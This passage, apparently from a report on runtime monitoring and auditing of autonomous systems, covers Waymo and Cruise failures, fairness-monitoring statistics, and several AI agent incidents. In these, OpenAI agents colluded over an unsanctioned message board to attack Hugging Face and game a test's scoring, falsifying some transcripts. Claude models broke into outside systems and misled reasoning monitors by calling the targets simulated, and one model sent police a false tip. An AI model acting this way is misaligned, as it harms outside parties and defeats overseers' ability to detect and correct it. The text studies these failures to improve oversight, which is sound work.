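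Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides in every city where it offered them. It said the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated". That description is hard to support, because there were eleven incidents in 40 days, all after a fix for the same problem. Calculating how often a car made this mistake would require the number of freeway trips, but even a low rate could be unacceptable where people are working on foot.

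The ban works even when the cars' perception fails, because a car that never joins a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Engineers can build a similar limit into a monitor by having it check whether the car is somewhere it can drive safely, which is often easier than judging each manoeuvre. But such a limit also stops many trips that would have been safe, and the freeway ban does not cover roadworks on city streets. By 30 November, Waymo had no other remedy for the closed-lane problem.

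### Privacy, networks, batteries and approval

More sensors would give a monitor more information about its surroundings, but they would also record more of people's lives. Calinescu and colleagues note that a care robot may need a camera to recognise residents or detect a fall, and that the camera raises privacy concerns for users and bystanders. Their design process lets engineers remove a capability that causes ethical problems or add one that a rule needs, but a camera in the bathroom could fit both descriptions.

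The depth cameras in the Japanese study are one compromise, since they record shapes and distances instead of ordinary pictures. Another is to analyse video on the robot and delete it unless the software detects a fall. But this deletes recordings of the falls that the software misses, which are the ones engineers most need to improve it.

Privacy rules can require sensing. A drone that must not film people in their gardens has to detect them first. Autili and colleagues suggest that a monitoring drone could change its sensors as well as its route. It might then use a low-resolution camera to check for people and switch on a high-resolution one only when nobody is there.

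A monitor that runs on a remote computer also needs a network. A connection that works 99.9% of the time will be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The engineers must decide in advance whether the system should stop or carry on unmonitored then. Neither option is good for a care robot. A better design would keep the urgent rules on the robot, such as the four-minute limit for calling help after a fall, and send only questions that can wait to the remote computer.

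Running the monitor onboard uses energy and adds weight. The small computer that ran SENTIL's checks drew less than 4 watts, which a car would hardly notice. A small drone would. Suppose a 1 kg drone needs 100 watts to hover and can fly for 30 minutes. The power needed to hover grows roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so adding a 50-gram computer raises it to

100 × 1.05^1.5 ≈ 108 watts.

The computer itself also draws 4 watts, which brings the total to about 112 watts and the flight time to about 27 minutes. The shorter flight may be an acceptable trade for checking written rules. But a data-centre chip that runs a large language model can draw hundreds of watts, so a drone this size would have to use such a model over a network.

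Battery charge can also factor into an ethical decision. Dennis and Fisher describe a simulated care robot that weighs eight ethical considerations when choosing between tasks such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and alerting a supervisor. One of the eight is "maintain readiness", which mainly concerns the robot's battery. If the robot delays charging to stay with one patient, it may be unable to help the next.

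Changing a monitor's rules can require rechecking the whole system. Under Calinescu and colleagues' process, a system that fails any stage of checking cannot go into use. De Sanctis and colleagues, by contrast, designed their enforcer to let engineers add rules while the robot is running. Quick changes are useful when a patient's needs change suddenly, but they leave less time to find out how a new rule interacts with the rest of the system.

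Waymo's school-bus failure shows how such an interaction can go unnoticed. The feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles had caused no such trouble before August 2025, when Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The feature then began to misfire. Engineers who rechecked only the code they had changed could easily have missed this.

The first known incident was on 22 September 2025, and Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November, eight weeks later. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an update had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal. A regulator that had to approve each version might have asked for more evidence, but its review could also have kept the original faulty version in use for longer.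 Developers can reduce the risk under either system by replaying recorded incidents through every new version before release.

### Five domains compared

These limits affect some kinds of system much more than others.

| Domain | Time available | What the monitor can observe | Fallback | Who may revise the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | Minutes after a fall; under a second before a collision | Movement and speech in some rooms; wishes only indirectly | Stop moving, ask the user or call a person | Developers and care providers, with users, within health and privacy law |
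| Road vehicle | Usually a few seconds or less | Nearby objects fairly well; temporary closures and hand signals less reliably | Slow down, pull over or ask for remote help | Lawmakers set traffic rules; regulators can restrict where the car drives |
| Drone | Seconds to avoid a collision; minutes to change a route | A wide view of the ground, but not what people below consider intrusive | Hover, fly home or land, while the battery lasts | Aviation authorities set flight rules; operators and communities can agree on the rest |
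| Weapon | Seconds under attack; hours for a planned strike | Poor, because enemies hide and civilians may look like fighters | Hold fire | States, through the law of war; commanders, through rules of engagement |
| Software agent | Usually as long as the check needs | Its own commands in full; their effects on outside systems and people less well | Pause the action or ask a person | The developer and the company using it, within the law |

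The weapon has one of the simplest fallbacks in the table, but perhaps the hardest perception task. A monitor that strongly defaults to holding fire can tolerate many doubtful identifications. That default is less safe when the weapon is defending people from an incoming missile, because they may die if it holds fire.

A software agent is the easiest of the five to interrupt, and its monitor can read every command exactly, but the monitor lacks reliable information about anything beyond those commands. A monitor that relied on Mythos 5's own description of its surroundings could have treated its targets as simulated, as Mythos 5 had reasoned they were. A separate list of the systems the agent was allowed to contact would have given the monitor an independent check.

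## Lapses that runtime monitors miss

A monitor with accurate sensors, clear rules and a safe fallback can still miss a lapse. It usually checks one system against written norms, using only what has happened so far. Some lapses break a norm that nobody wrote down. Others show up only over a longer period, or across more decisions or systems than the monitor covers.

| Lapse | Example | Why a live check misses it |
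|---|---|---|
| Breach of an unwritten norm | A companion robot discourages its user from seeing friends | No rule mentions friends, so nothing triggers an alarm |
| Neglect of a duty with no deadline | A care robot never tells the family about a fall | It could still tell them tomorrow |
| Unfair pattern across decisions | A bank approves one group less often than another | Each refusal may look justified |
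| Slow harm | A lending policy gradually lowers one group's credit scores | Each loan complies with the rules |
| Harm divided among agents | Three agents each give an insurer one harmless fact, and together the facts identify a patient | Each agent's monitor has only one of the facts |

Only people can add a missing norm, and they often notice the gap after someone complains. The other four problems would remain even if the rules were complete.

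### What an unfinished trace can settle

Monitorability concerns what a monitor can conclude from an unfinished trace.

A monitor checking the rule "never share a patient's data without consent" returns "false" as soon as an unauthorised disclosure occurs, just as it would for a forbidden emergency call. It can't return "true" while the robot is running, because the next disclosure might be unauthorised.

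For the duty "eventually tell the family about this fall", the verdict becomes "true" as soon as the robot tells them. If the robot has said nothing after a month, the verdict is still inconclusive, because the robot could tell them the next day.

A recurring duty is even harder to monitor. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the example of a system that must eventually acknowledge every request. The care robot's equivalent is to eventually tell the family about every fall. A monitor can never return "true", because the robot might fail to report a later fall, or "false", because a missing report might still arrive.

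| Norm | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never share data without consent | No | Yes, at the first breach |
| Eventually tell the family about this fall | Yes, once the robot tells them | No |
| Tell the family about this fall within 24 hours | Yes | Yes, after 24 hours |
| Tell the family about every fall within 24 hours | No | Yes, at the first missed deadline |
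| Eventually tell the family about every fall | No | No |

Bollig calls a norm monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still produce a definite verdict. The first four norms in the table meet this definition, but the last does not.

A monitor can also lose the ability to reach a verdict partway through a run. Suppose a robot must either complete a handover in its first hour or keep checking in with a nurse for as long as it runs. If it completes the handover, the monitor returns "true". If it doesn't, only the duty to keep checking in remains, and no later event can prove that the robot has met or violated it. Bollig's notes call a trace "ugly" once it reaches this point. They also show that, given a model of the system, software can test whether a rule is monitorable, so engineers can find rules with this problem before deployment.

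Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for the request-and-acknowledge rule. They are right that a monitor can't give a verdict on this rule, but it could still be useful in practice by listing every fall the robot has not yet reported and the number of days since each. A nurse could then decide that three weeks is too long, in effect adding a deadline. Writing a deadline into the rule solves the problem more reliably, although someone has to justify choosing 24 hours over 48.

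An auditor has an advantage over a runtime monitor once the robot has left service, because the trace is then complete. If the trace contains a fall but no report to the family, the robot failed in its duty.

### Fairness across many decisions

Suppose a bank's software approves 60% of loan applicants from group A and 50% from group B. Any single refusal might be due to a poor credit record, so the evidence of unfair treatment is in the two groups' overall approval rates.

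Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, describe two common ways to compare the groups. Demographic parity compares approval rates among all applicants, while equal opportunity compares them only among applicants who would repay. Their monitors updated each verdict in less than a millisecond, so computing time is not an obstacle, but the evidence accumulates slowly.

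Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, reduce the problem to a series of coin tosses. In the bank example, heads is an approval, tails is a refusal, and each group has its own coin. The probability of heads may change from one toss to the next. They define three measures:

- **Outcome fairness** is the share of heads so far.
- **Bias fairness** is the average probability of heads over all the tosses so far.
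- **Current fairness** is the probability of heads for the latest toss.

If xᵢ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, outcome fairness after t tosses is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ) / t.

A value of one half is fair for a single coin. When there are two groups, the monitor compares their values.

A monitor can calculate outcome fairness exactly by keeping a running average. But lending software that treats both groups identically might, by chance, approve six of the first ten applicants from group A and five of the first ten from group B. To judge whether the software tends to favour one group, the monitor has to estimate a probability it cannot observe, so it reports an interval, such as "between 45% and 55%", that probably contains the true value.

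A monitor is pointwise sound if, at any particular moment, its interval has at least the stated chance, say 95%, of containing the true value. It is uniformly sound if there is at least a 95% chance that every interval it ever reports contains the true value. The pointwise guarantee is enough for someone who checks once, on a date chosen in advance, but someone who watches continuously and acts on the first alarm needs the uniform one, because every extra look is another chance to be misled. Cano and colleagues point out that a pointwise sound monitor that runs forever will almost certainly be wrong at some point.

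### How many decisions a verdict takes

Assume for now that each group's approval probability never changes and that decisions are independent. Rearranging the earlier formula for the number of simulation samples, which comes from a result called Hoeffding's inequality, gives each group's observed rate a margin of

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

on either side, where n is the number of decisions about that group and δ is the permitted chance of error. For 95% confidence overall, the monitor can split the 5% error equally, so δ is 0.025 for each group.

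An observed ten-point gap excludes zero once the two intervals no longer overlap. With equal groups, that happens when each margin is below five points:

n > ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 876.4

The monitor therefore needs 877 decisions per group, or 1,754 in all.

For continuous checking, Cano and colleagues give a wider margin:

ε = √( 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln(n)/√6) + ln(2/δ)) / n )

This raises the requirement to about 4,000 decisions per group. A company could also plan twelve checks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. The table gives the number of decisions needed per group under each plan.

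| Observed gap | One check at a fixed time | Twelve planned checks | Check after every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 98 | 153 | About 415 |
| 10 points | 877 | 1,374 | About 4,000 |
| 5 points | 3,506 | 5,494 | About 16,600 |

Continuous checking can catch a large gap early. If the bank checked only once, at the 877th decision in each group, a thirty-point gap would go unreported until then, whereas a continuous monitor could report it after about 415.

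These figures depend on the method. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two rates, instead of to each rate separately, cuts 877 to 369. But the table is calculated for an observed gap of exactly ten points. If the true gap is ten points, the observed gap will be smaller about half the time, so detecting the true gap reliably takes more data.

People can be harmed during this wait even when the monitor works as designed. A bank that decides on ten applicants from each group every day would need 88 days to reach 877 applicants per group. If the true gap in approval rates were ten percentage points, about 88 people from group B would by then have missed out on loans they would have received at group A's rate. With the continuous monitor, the wait would be about 13 months, and about 400 people would have missed out.

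Checking takes even longer when a group is small. If group B supplied only a tenth of the applicants, a single check would need 3,900 decisions in total instead of 1,754. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) tested this problem in simulation. Its monitor checks whether an update to a software agent harms any group more than 15% of the time. The monitor uses a different formula for continuous checking, which would require about 4,200 decisions per group in the bank example.

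They tried 18 combinations of group size, distance from the 15% threshold and share of outcomes observed. The monitor reliably separated safe updates from harmful ones within 20,000 attempted observations in only four of them. The rarest group made up 2% of cases, so 20,000 attempts would yield about 400 outcomes for it. With two groups and a 5% error allowance, their formula leaves a margin of about 14 percentage points on either side of that group's harm rate, which is larger than any distance from the threshold they tested.

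Behera and Payal's monitor returns "cannot determine" in such cases, which is less misleading than reporting no problem. But an operator still has to decide whether to keep the update running. If the operator treats that result as permission, the rarest groups get the least protection.

Monitors can also miss lapses because outcomes are missing. People an agent has treated badly may stop using it and never report what happened, yet Behera and Payal assume that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to whether harm occurred. Similarly, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Cano and colleagues note that the standard model of lending assumes the bank also learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Without that assumption, a monitor of equal opportunity cannot identify the most important people to count, the refused applicants who would have repaid.

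### Why no monitor can settle the long run

The calculations above assume that the bank's behaviour never changes. Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably estimate long-run outcome fairness without some assumption about change.

Suppose the bank refuses its first 1,000 applicants from group B. If it keeps refusing everyone, the long-run approval rate is zero. If it approves everyone from the 1,001st applicant onwards, the long-run rate is 100%, because the early refusals become a negligible share of the total. Both cases begin with the same trace, so the monitor cannot distinguish them at that point. Waiting for a million decisions doesn't help, because the policy could change right after.

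A monitor can do worse with a wrong assumption about the system than with no assumption. Cano and colleagues describe a process that alternates between two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, but rarely switches. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. A monitor designed for a single unchanging coin will collect plenty of data from one phase and report with high confidence that the long run is biased.

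They also give a bound that allows for hidden phases like these. It requires a limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the process takes to stop depending on where it started. The number of decisions needed is the number for an unchanging coin multiplied by nine times the mixing time. If the mixing time were 100 decisions, the bank's single check for a ten-point gap would need about 789,000 decisions per group instead of 877. Few banks could wait that long, and an outsider may have no way to establish the mixing time.

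The long run is also probably not always the right period to judge. Someone refused during a 10% phase gets no benefit from a 90% phase two years later. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* about a system that shares a resource between two clients. Each grant goes entirely to one client, but a long-run average can hide a period in which one client receives nothing.

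One proposal is a discounted average, which gives less weight to decisions further from the moment in question. Suppose a care robot spends 500 turns helping only patient A and the next 500 helping only patient B. With an ordinary average, A's share of the turns is 50%. If each turn counts 1% less than the one after it, A's share at the end is below 1%, which reveals the neglect.

A monitor can also compute the discounted average over future turns, to check whether the robot makes up for favouring one patient. An exact verdict may then take arbitrarily long, and the paper proves that a monitor with finite memory can't always produce one. Allowing a small error solves this. If each later turn counts 10% less than the one before, 43 further turns are enough to determine the average to within one percentage point. But someone has to choose the discount. A steep discount makes the average sensitive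 to chance runs of bad luck, while a shallow one brings back the original problem.

An enforcer can control long-run outcomes instead of predicting them. Cano and colleagues describe one that approves the next applicant if the approval rate is at or below a target and refuses them otherwise. This keeps the rate close to the target however the underlying system behaves. But the enforcer ignores applicants' circumstances, so it achieves fair totals by making arbitrary individual decisions.

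Other enforcers, called fairness shields, try to intervene as little as possible. According to *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026), an earlier design guarantees fairness only at set intervals. A bank that had to be fair after every 100 loan decisions could refuse most applicants from one group early on and make up for it near the end. The check at decision 100 would find nothing wrong, even though the people refused early might have needed the money when they applied.

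### Harm that builds slowly

A policy can pass a fairness test at every decision and still make a group worse off. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that offers loans to eligible members of two groups with equal probability. One group starts with lower credit scores and defaults more often, which lowers its scores further and widens the gap between the groups.

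Suppose each group has 1,000 members and the bank makes 100 loans to each. Every repayment raises the borrower's score by one point, and every default lowers it by one.

| | Repayments | Defaults | Change in group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring group | 90 | 10 | +0.08 |
| Lower-scoring group | 40 | 60 | −0.02 |

The gap grows by 0.1 points in one round. That is too small to notice, but after 100 similar rounds the gap would have grown by ten points. A monitor that checks only whether the bank lends equally would report nothing in any of those rounds.

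The 2023 paper proposes a monitor that tracks the credit-score gap itself, updating its estimate after each loan without requiring access to the bank's policy. In simulations, it produced tight estimates. But the engineers have to supply a "change function", which specifies how much each event alters a group's average. If a default actually lowered a score by three points but the function specified one, the monitor would miss most of the harm, recording a fall of 0.02 per round in the lower-scoring group's average when the real fall was 0.14.

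Evidence of slow harm can also disappear as the harm continues. The same paper describes voice assistants that serve non-native English speakers less well. If those users give up, the developer collects less of their speech, and the next version may serve them even worse. A monitor that counts complaints might show an improvement because the users with the most to complain about have left.

Some norms include a waiting period in their definition. COMPAS is software that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One fairness norm for it, called equalised odds, compares how often the software correctly and incorrectly labels people in different groups as high risk. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner et al., 2026) monitored this norm using the real COMPAS data, counting a new offence only if it occurred within two years of the assessment. The monitor can update instantly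 when the data arrive, but the court may have acted on the prediction two years earlier.

Hidden faults can have the same effect without any fixed delay. Bollig describes a system in which an invisible error always leads to a visible sign, but after an unpredictable number of steps. A monitor will eventually detect the error, but engineers can't promise that it will do so within any fixed time.

Baumeister and colleagues also used their tool on Google Play's moderation decisions from December 2025. The share of decisions made automatically stayed above 90% for content in Italian and English. For German, it often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, possibly because fewer German-speaking moderators were working then. Their rule compared languages, and they appear to have noticed the weekend pattern by looking at the graph. A monitor that raised alarms only about differences between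 languages would have missed it. A difference in automation is also not necessarily unfair, since that depends on whether people or software make better decisions about German content.

### Harm divided among agents

A monitor attached to one agent may have too little information to recognise a lapse that several agents commit together. Suppose a hospital uses three software agents and forbids any message that contains both a name and a diagnosis. One agent tells an insurer that a named patient lives in a certain village, another gives the patient's date of birth, and a third reports that someone from that village born on that date has cancer. All three agents comply with the rule, but the insurer can still combine their messages to work out who is ill.

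In Bollig's account of partial observation, an observer can't distinguish a harmful run from a harmless one if the two look identical to it, however well it reasons. The agent that gives the date of birth sends the same message whether or not the others have sent theirs. Only a monitor that combines all three messages can detect the disclosure, and it must know that they concern the same patient.

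In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the largest known case of agents acting together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. It did not know at the time that they were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

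METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed much of what happened. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

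About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the work. The investigators sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that nine of those agents had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents. Someone reading only one of those transcripts could see an agent carrying out a task for another agent, but not how large the organisation was.

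Individual acts also looked different in the combined records. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, at the risk of failing their tasks, to gather information for the group. A monitor that checked each agent separately could easily have recorded this as an ordinary failure, but the messages showed that it was part of a shared project.

Identifying the agents' motive for the attack also depended on later analysis. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system, although stealing the test's answers was an obvious explanation. As a preventive measure, locking away the answers would not have removed the incentive to learn how scoring worked.

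Because there was so much material, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The records missed a small part of the communication, and the agents under investigation had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small. The account of these agents' motives rests largely on their written reasoning, but their messages and actions support it.

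The incident is good evidence that later analysis can reveal coordination and motive, but weaker evidence that live monitoring had to fail. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so a monitor reading that reasoning might have flagged them individually. A simpler rule, that isolated agents must never communicate, could have worked sooner because a monitor can detect a violation at the first message. The main message board opened on 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so an alarm on the first evening would have left more than two days to intervene.

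Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, notes in a short summary with the same title that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. It was therefore outside their remit to examine whether OpenAI had such a check and why it did not stop the agents. Greenblatt also reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. By reviewing those earlier records, OpenAI could have learned which rule its live monitors needed in July.

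## Lapses that retrospective audits miss

A retrospective audit can find a lapse only if the system recorded it and the record lasts until someone has a reason to look for it. The operator also has to hand over everything relevant, and the auditor has to pick the right trace out of thousands. Even then, the finding may come too late to undo the damage.

### Missing and overwritten records

A log mostly covers what a system detected. Suppose a care robot's speech software can't understand a user with a strong accent. When she asks for water, the robot logs no request, so it appears to have answered every request it received. An auditor comparing response rates would find nothing wrong, because the users it served worst would have left the least evidence. Keeping the raw audio would expose the problem, but it would also preserve her private conversations.

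Other records are kept only briefly. Flight recorders keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders keep 30 seconds. That is enough for crashes, which are obvious and usually stop the recording. Many ethical lapses aren't obvious and don't stop the recording. If a robot with a 25-hour recorder ignores a fall on Monday and the family complains on Thursday, the robot has already overwritten Monday's data. A 30-second recorder couldn't cover the four minutes in the fall rule. An investigator might see that the robot wasn't calling for help at the end, but not whether the user had refused help at the start.

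Slow lapses are even harder to detect. A companion robot might gradually talk its user out of seeing friends over six months. An auditor who reviewed 25 hours of that period would see about 0.6% of it. The auditor might find the robot discouraging one visit, which could be good advice if the friend had flu, but could not see the pattern.

Storage limits hardly justify keeping a care robot's records for such a short time. The draft standard for the ethical black box suggests a sensor record every two seconds, or 43,200 a day. At an assumed 200 bytes each, a year of records would take about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Camera images taken every ten seconds, at 50 kilobytes each, would take about 158 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a better reason to delete the images, since a year of them would show most of what a person did at home. An operator could keep decisions and their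 reasons for a year but delete images after a week unless someone asks to preserve them. The operator would still lose the images of any lapse that nobody noticed within the week.

### Near misses and unaware victims

A near miss is a failure that happens to cause no harm, such as when a badly written maintenance procedure causes a fault and the pilots abort the take-off. Airlines and hospitals investigate near misses because these reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Winfield and colleagues report that England's National Health Service receives over 2 million reports of safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 involve moderate to severe harm or death. The other 97% or so are mostly warnings that would have gone unnoticed if staff had not reported them.

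Robotics has much thinner records. Winfield and colleagues searched a US database of workplace accidents since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 cases, all of them injuries and 29 fatal. A federal institute counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. The keyword search found fewer than half as many deaths over a longer period, and no near misses. Surgical robots are an exception. US regulators collected 10,624 reports about them between 2000 and 2013, and about three-quarters of these described malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths.

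Ethical near misses are harder to notice than mechanical ones. A robot might be about to tell a visitor its user's diagnosis when the doorbell interrupts it. Nobody has anything to report, and the trace shows the problem only if the robot logs actions it planned but never took.

Sometimes people don't know that a lapse has affected them. Winfield and colleagues warn that social robots can cause psychological harm, for instance by leading a user to believe that the robot cares for them. A user who still believes this is unlikely to complain, so an audit triggered by complaints will miss the most successful deceptions.

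### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, an AI agent gave false information to the police, who did not find out for 81 days. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and included a Philadelphia police tip form. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a message claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank.

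ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, though officials did not explain why. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, though Anthropic's own report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

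Both organisations had evidence of the lapse throughout, since Anthropic had run the model and the police had the message. The police found the message in the website's tip records once they knew about it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Until then, they had no reason to search their spam for a message from an AI. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents would not have shortened the first 72 days, because these deadlines generally start when a company learns of the incident.

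An auditor could also have read the transcript and approved it. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms. The company believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, but a detective who received the tip could not have known this.

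Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases found so far as having "minimal real-world impact". The tip had little impact largely because of luck. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work and raised a family's hopes. The company has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. It has also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests, although this is weaker evidence that they would block new ones.

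### Lapses outside the sample

Auditors who can't read everything have to choose what to read. If they review a random share f of all traces, and k traces each contain a lapse, the chance that they find none is

(1 − f)^k.

This assumes that each lapse has an independent chance of entering the sample and that reviewers recognise every lapse they read. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 care robots makes 50,000 norm-related decisions a day and an auditor reviews 500 of them, or 1%. If 50 of the day's decisions are lapses, the chance that all 50 escape is

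0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

On most days, the auditor would find nothing. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 lapses, the auditor would need to review about 5.8% of decisions, or 2,900 a day. If a sample of 500 contains no lapses, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that lapses make up less than about 0.6% of decisions, or 300 a day.

If the robots commit 50 lapses every day, the chance that the auditor finds none for six days in a row is below 5%. Random review is therefore fairly good at catching persistent problems but poor at catching rare ones. Its success also depends on whether the auditor samples individual decisions or whole robots. If one faulty robot commits all 50 lapses and the auditor reviews every decision by ten randomly chosen robots, the review will miss them all 99% of the time.

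Targeted review can do much better with the same effort. Suppose software flags 500 suspicious decisions a day and catches 60% of a familiar kind of lapse, such as a missed call for help, but none of an unfamiliar kind, such as discouraging visits from friends. Suppose also that there are 50 lapses of one kind or the other, as in the table.

| How the auditor uses 500 reviews | Familiar lapses found, on average | Chance that all 50 unfamiliar lapses escape |
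|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.5 | 61% |
| All flagged decisions | 30 | 100% |
| 400 flagged, 100 random | About 24 | About 90% |

When auditors review flagged decisions, they keep finding the kinds of lapse they already know about and may conclude that no others exist. They can also badly overestimate how common the familiar kind is, because 6% of flagged decisions (30 of 500) are lapses, compared with 0.1% of all decisions. The mixed plan finds about six fewer familiar lapses a day but has some chance of finding unfamiliar ones. Over 30 days, its random reviews would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one unfamiliar lapse, if such lapses continued at the same rate.

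Random review can't reliably catch what a search for extremely rare incidents misses. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins to outside systems, its first pass left about 472 million unflagged. If reviewers then read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident, which would still allow for hundreds of thousands of missed incidents.

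Reviewers can also read the right transcript and misjudge it. In July 2026, Anthropic described three of its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded in September that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that the targets were simulated. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Here, the complete transcript gave the later check no advantage, because it included the misleading argument.

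### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her beneath it.

The taxi's software detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove off again and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching about 11 km/h. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that later examined the data, found that one of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified or tracked them as part of a person.

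Before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash, more than 100 of its employees knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. The company's public statements described the hit-and-run and its own car's braking but left out the dragging. At the meetings, staff tried to play the full video and relied on it to show the dragging, which nobody from Cruise mentioned aloud. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

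California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only footage that ended at the first stop. Cruise disputed this. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's first two written crash reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also omitted the dragging.

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits; two days later Cruise halts driverless service nationwide |
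| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash; its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigns |
| December 2023 | Cruise dismisses nine executives and cuts about 900 jobs |
| June 2024 | California's utilities regulator approves a $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
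| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxi business |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum beside the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits and the public's trust did far more damage than the fines.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to deceive them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission to federal prosecutors. The firm's timeline remains useful, but its more charitable view of Cruise's motives deserves less weight because Cruise was paying for the investigation.

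The car had filmed the dragging, so better recording would not have helped the regulators. They needed the footage itself, sent automatically or on demand, instead of the company's account of it. Outside reviewers of AI companies face a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They suggest finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and having a non-profit body that can revoke auditors' accreditation.

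### Found too late to undo

Several of the known cases involving software agents went undetected for months.

| Lapse | When it happened | When the company found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic was collecting transcripts for outside evaluators |
| Earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed first | April 2026 | July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face |
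| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Anthropic found it, and the police learned of it only from the company |

In the second case, Android Authority reports that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Without that announcement, the April break-in might have gone undetected for longer.

How much a late finding can help depends on the harm. The police could have deleted the false tip at any time. A bank can offer a loan to someone it wrongly refused, but she may have lost the house by then. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. The company might restore the records from a backup, but nobody can make the data private again if copies have spread. In another, 15 systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, and the model used credentials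 leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The owner of a leaked password can easily change it, but only after learning of the leak.

### Which failures better logging would cure

| Why the audit misses the lapse | Would better logging help? |
|---|---|
| The system never recorded the event | Yes, if its sensors could detect the event |
| The system overwrote the record | Yes, with longer storage or a way to preserve chosen data |
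| Nobody reported a near miss | Partly; the system could log actions it planned but abandoned, but someone would have to read them |
| The victim doesn't know | Partly; the log could identify whom to notify once someone finds the lapse |
| The lapse is outside the sample | Partly; better labels make targeting easier, but extra records also add to the reading |
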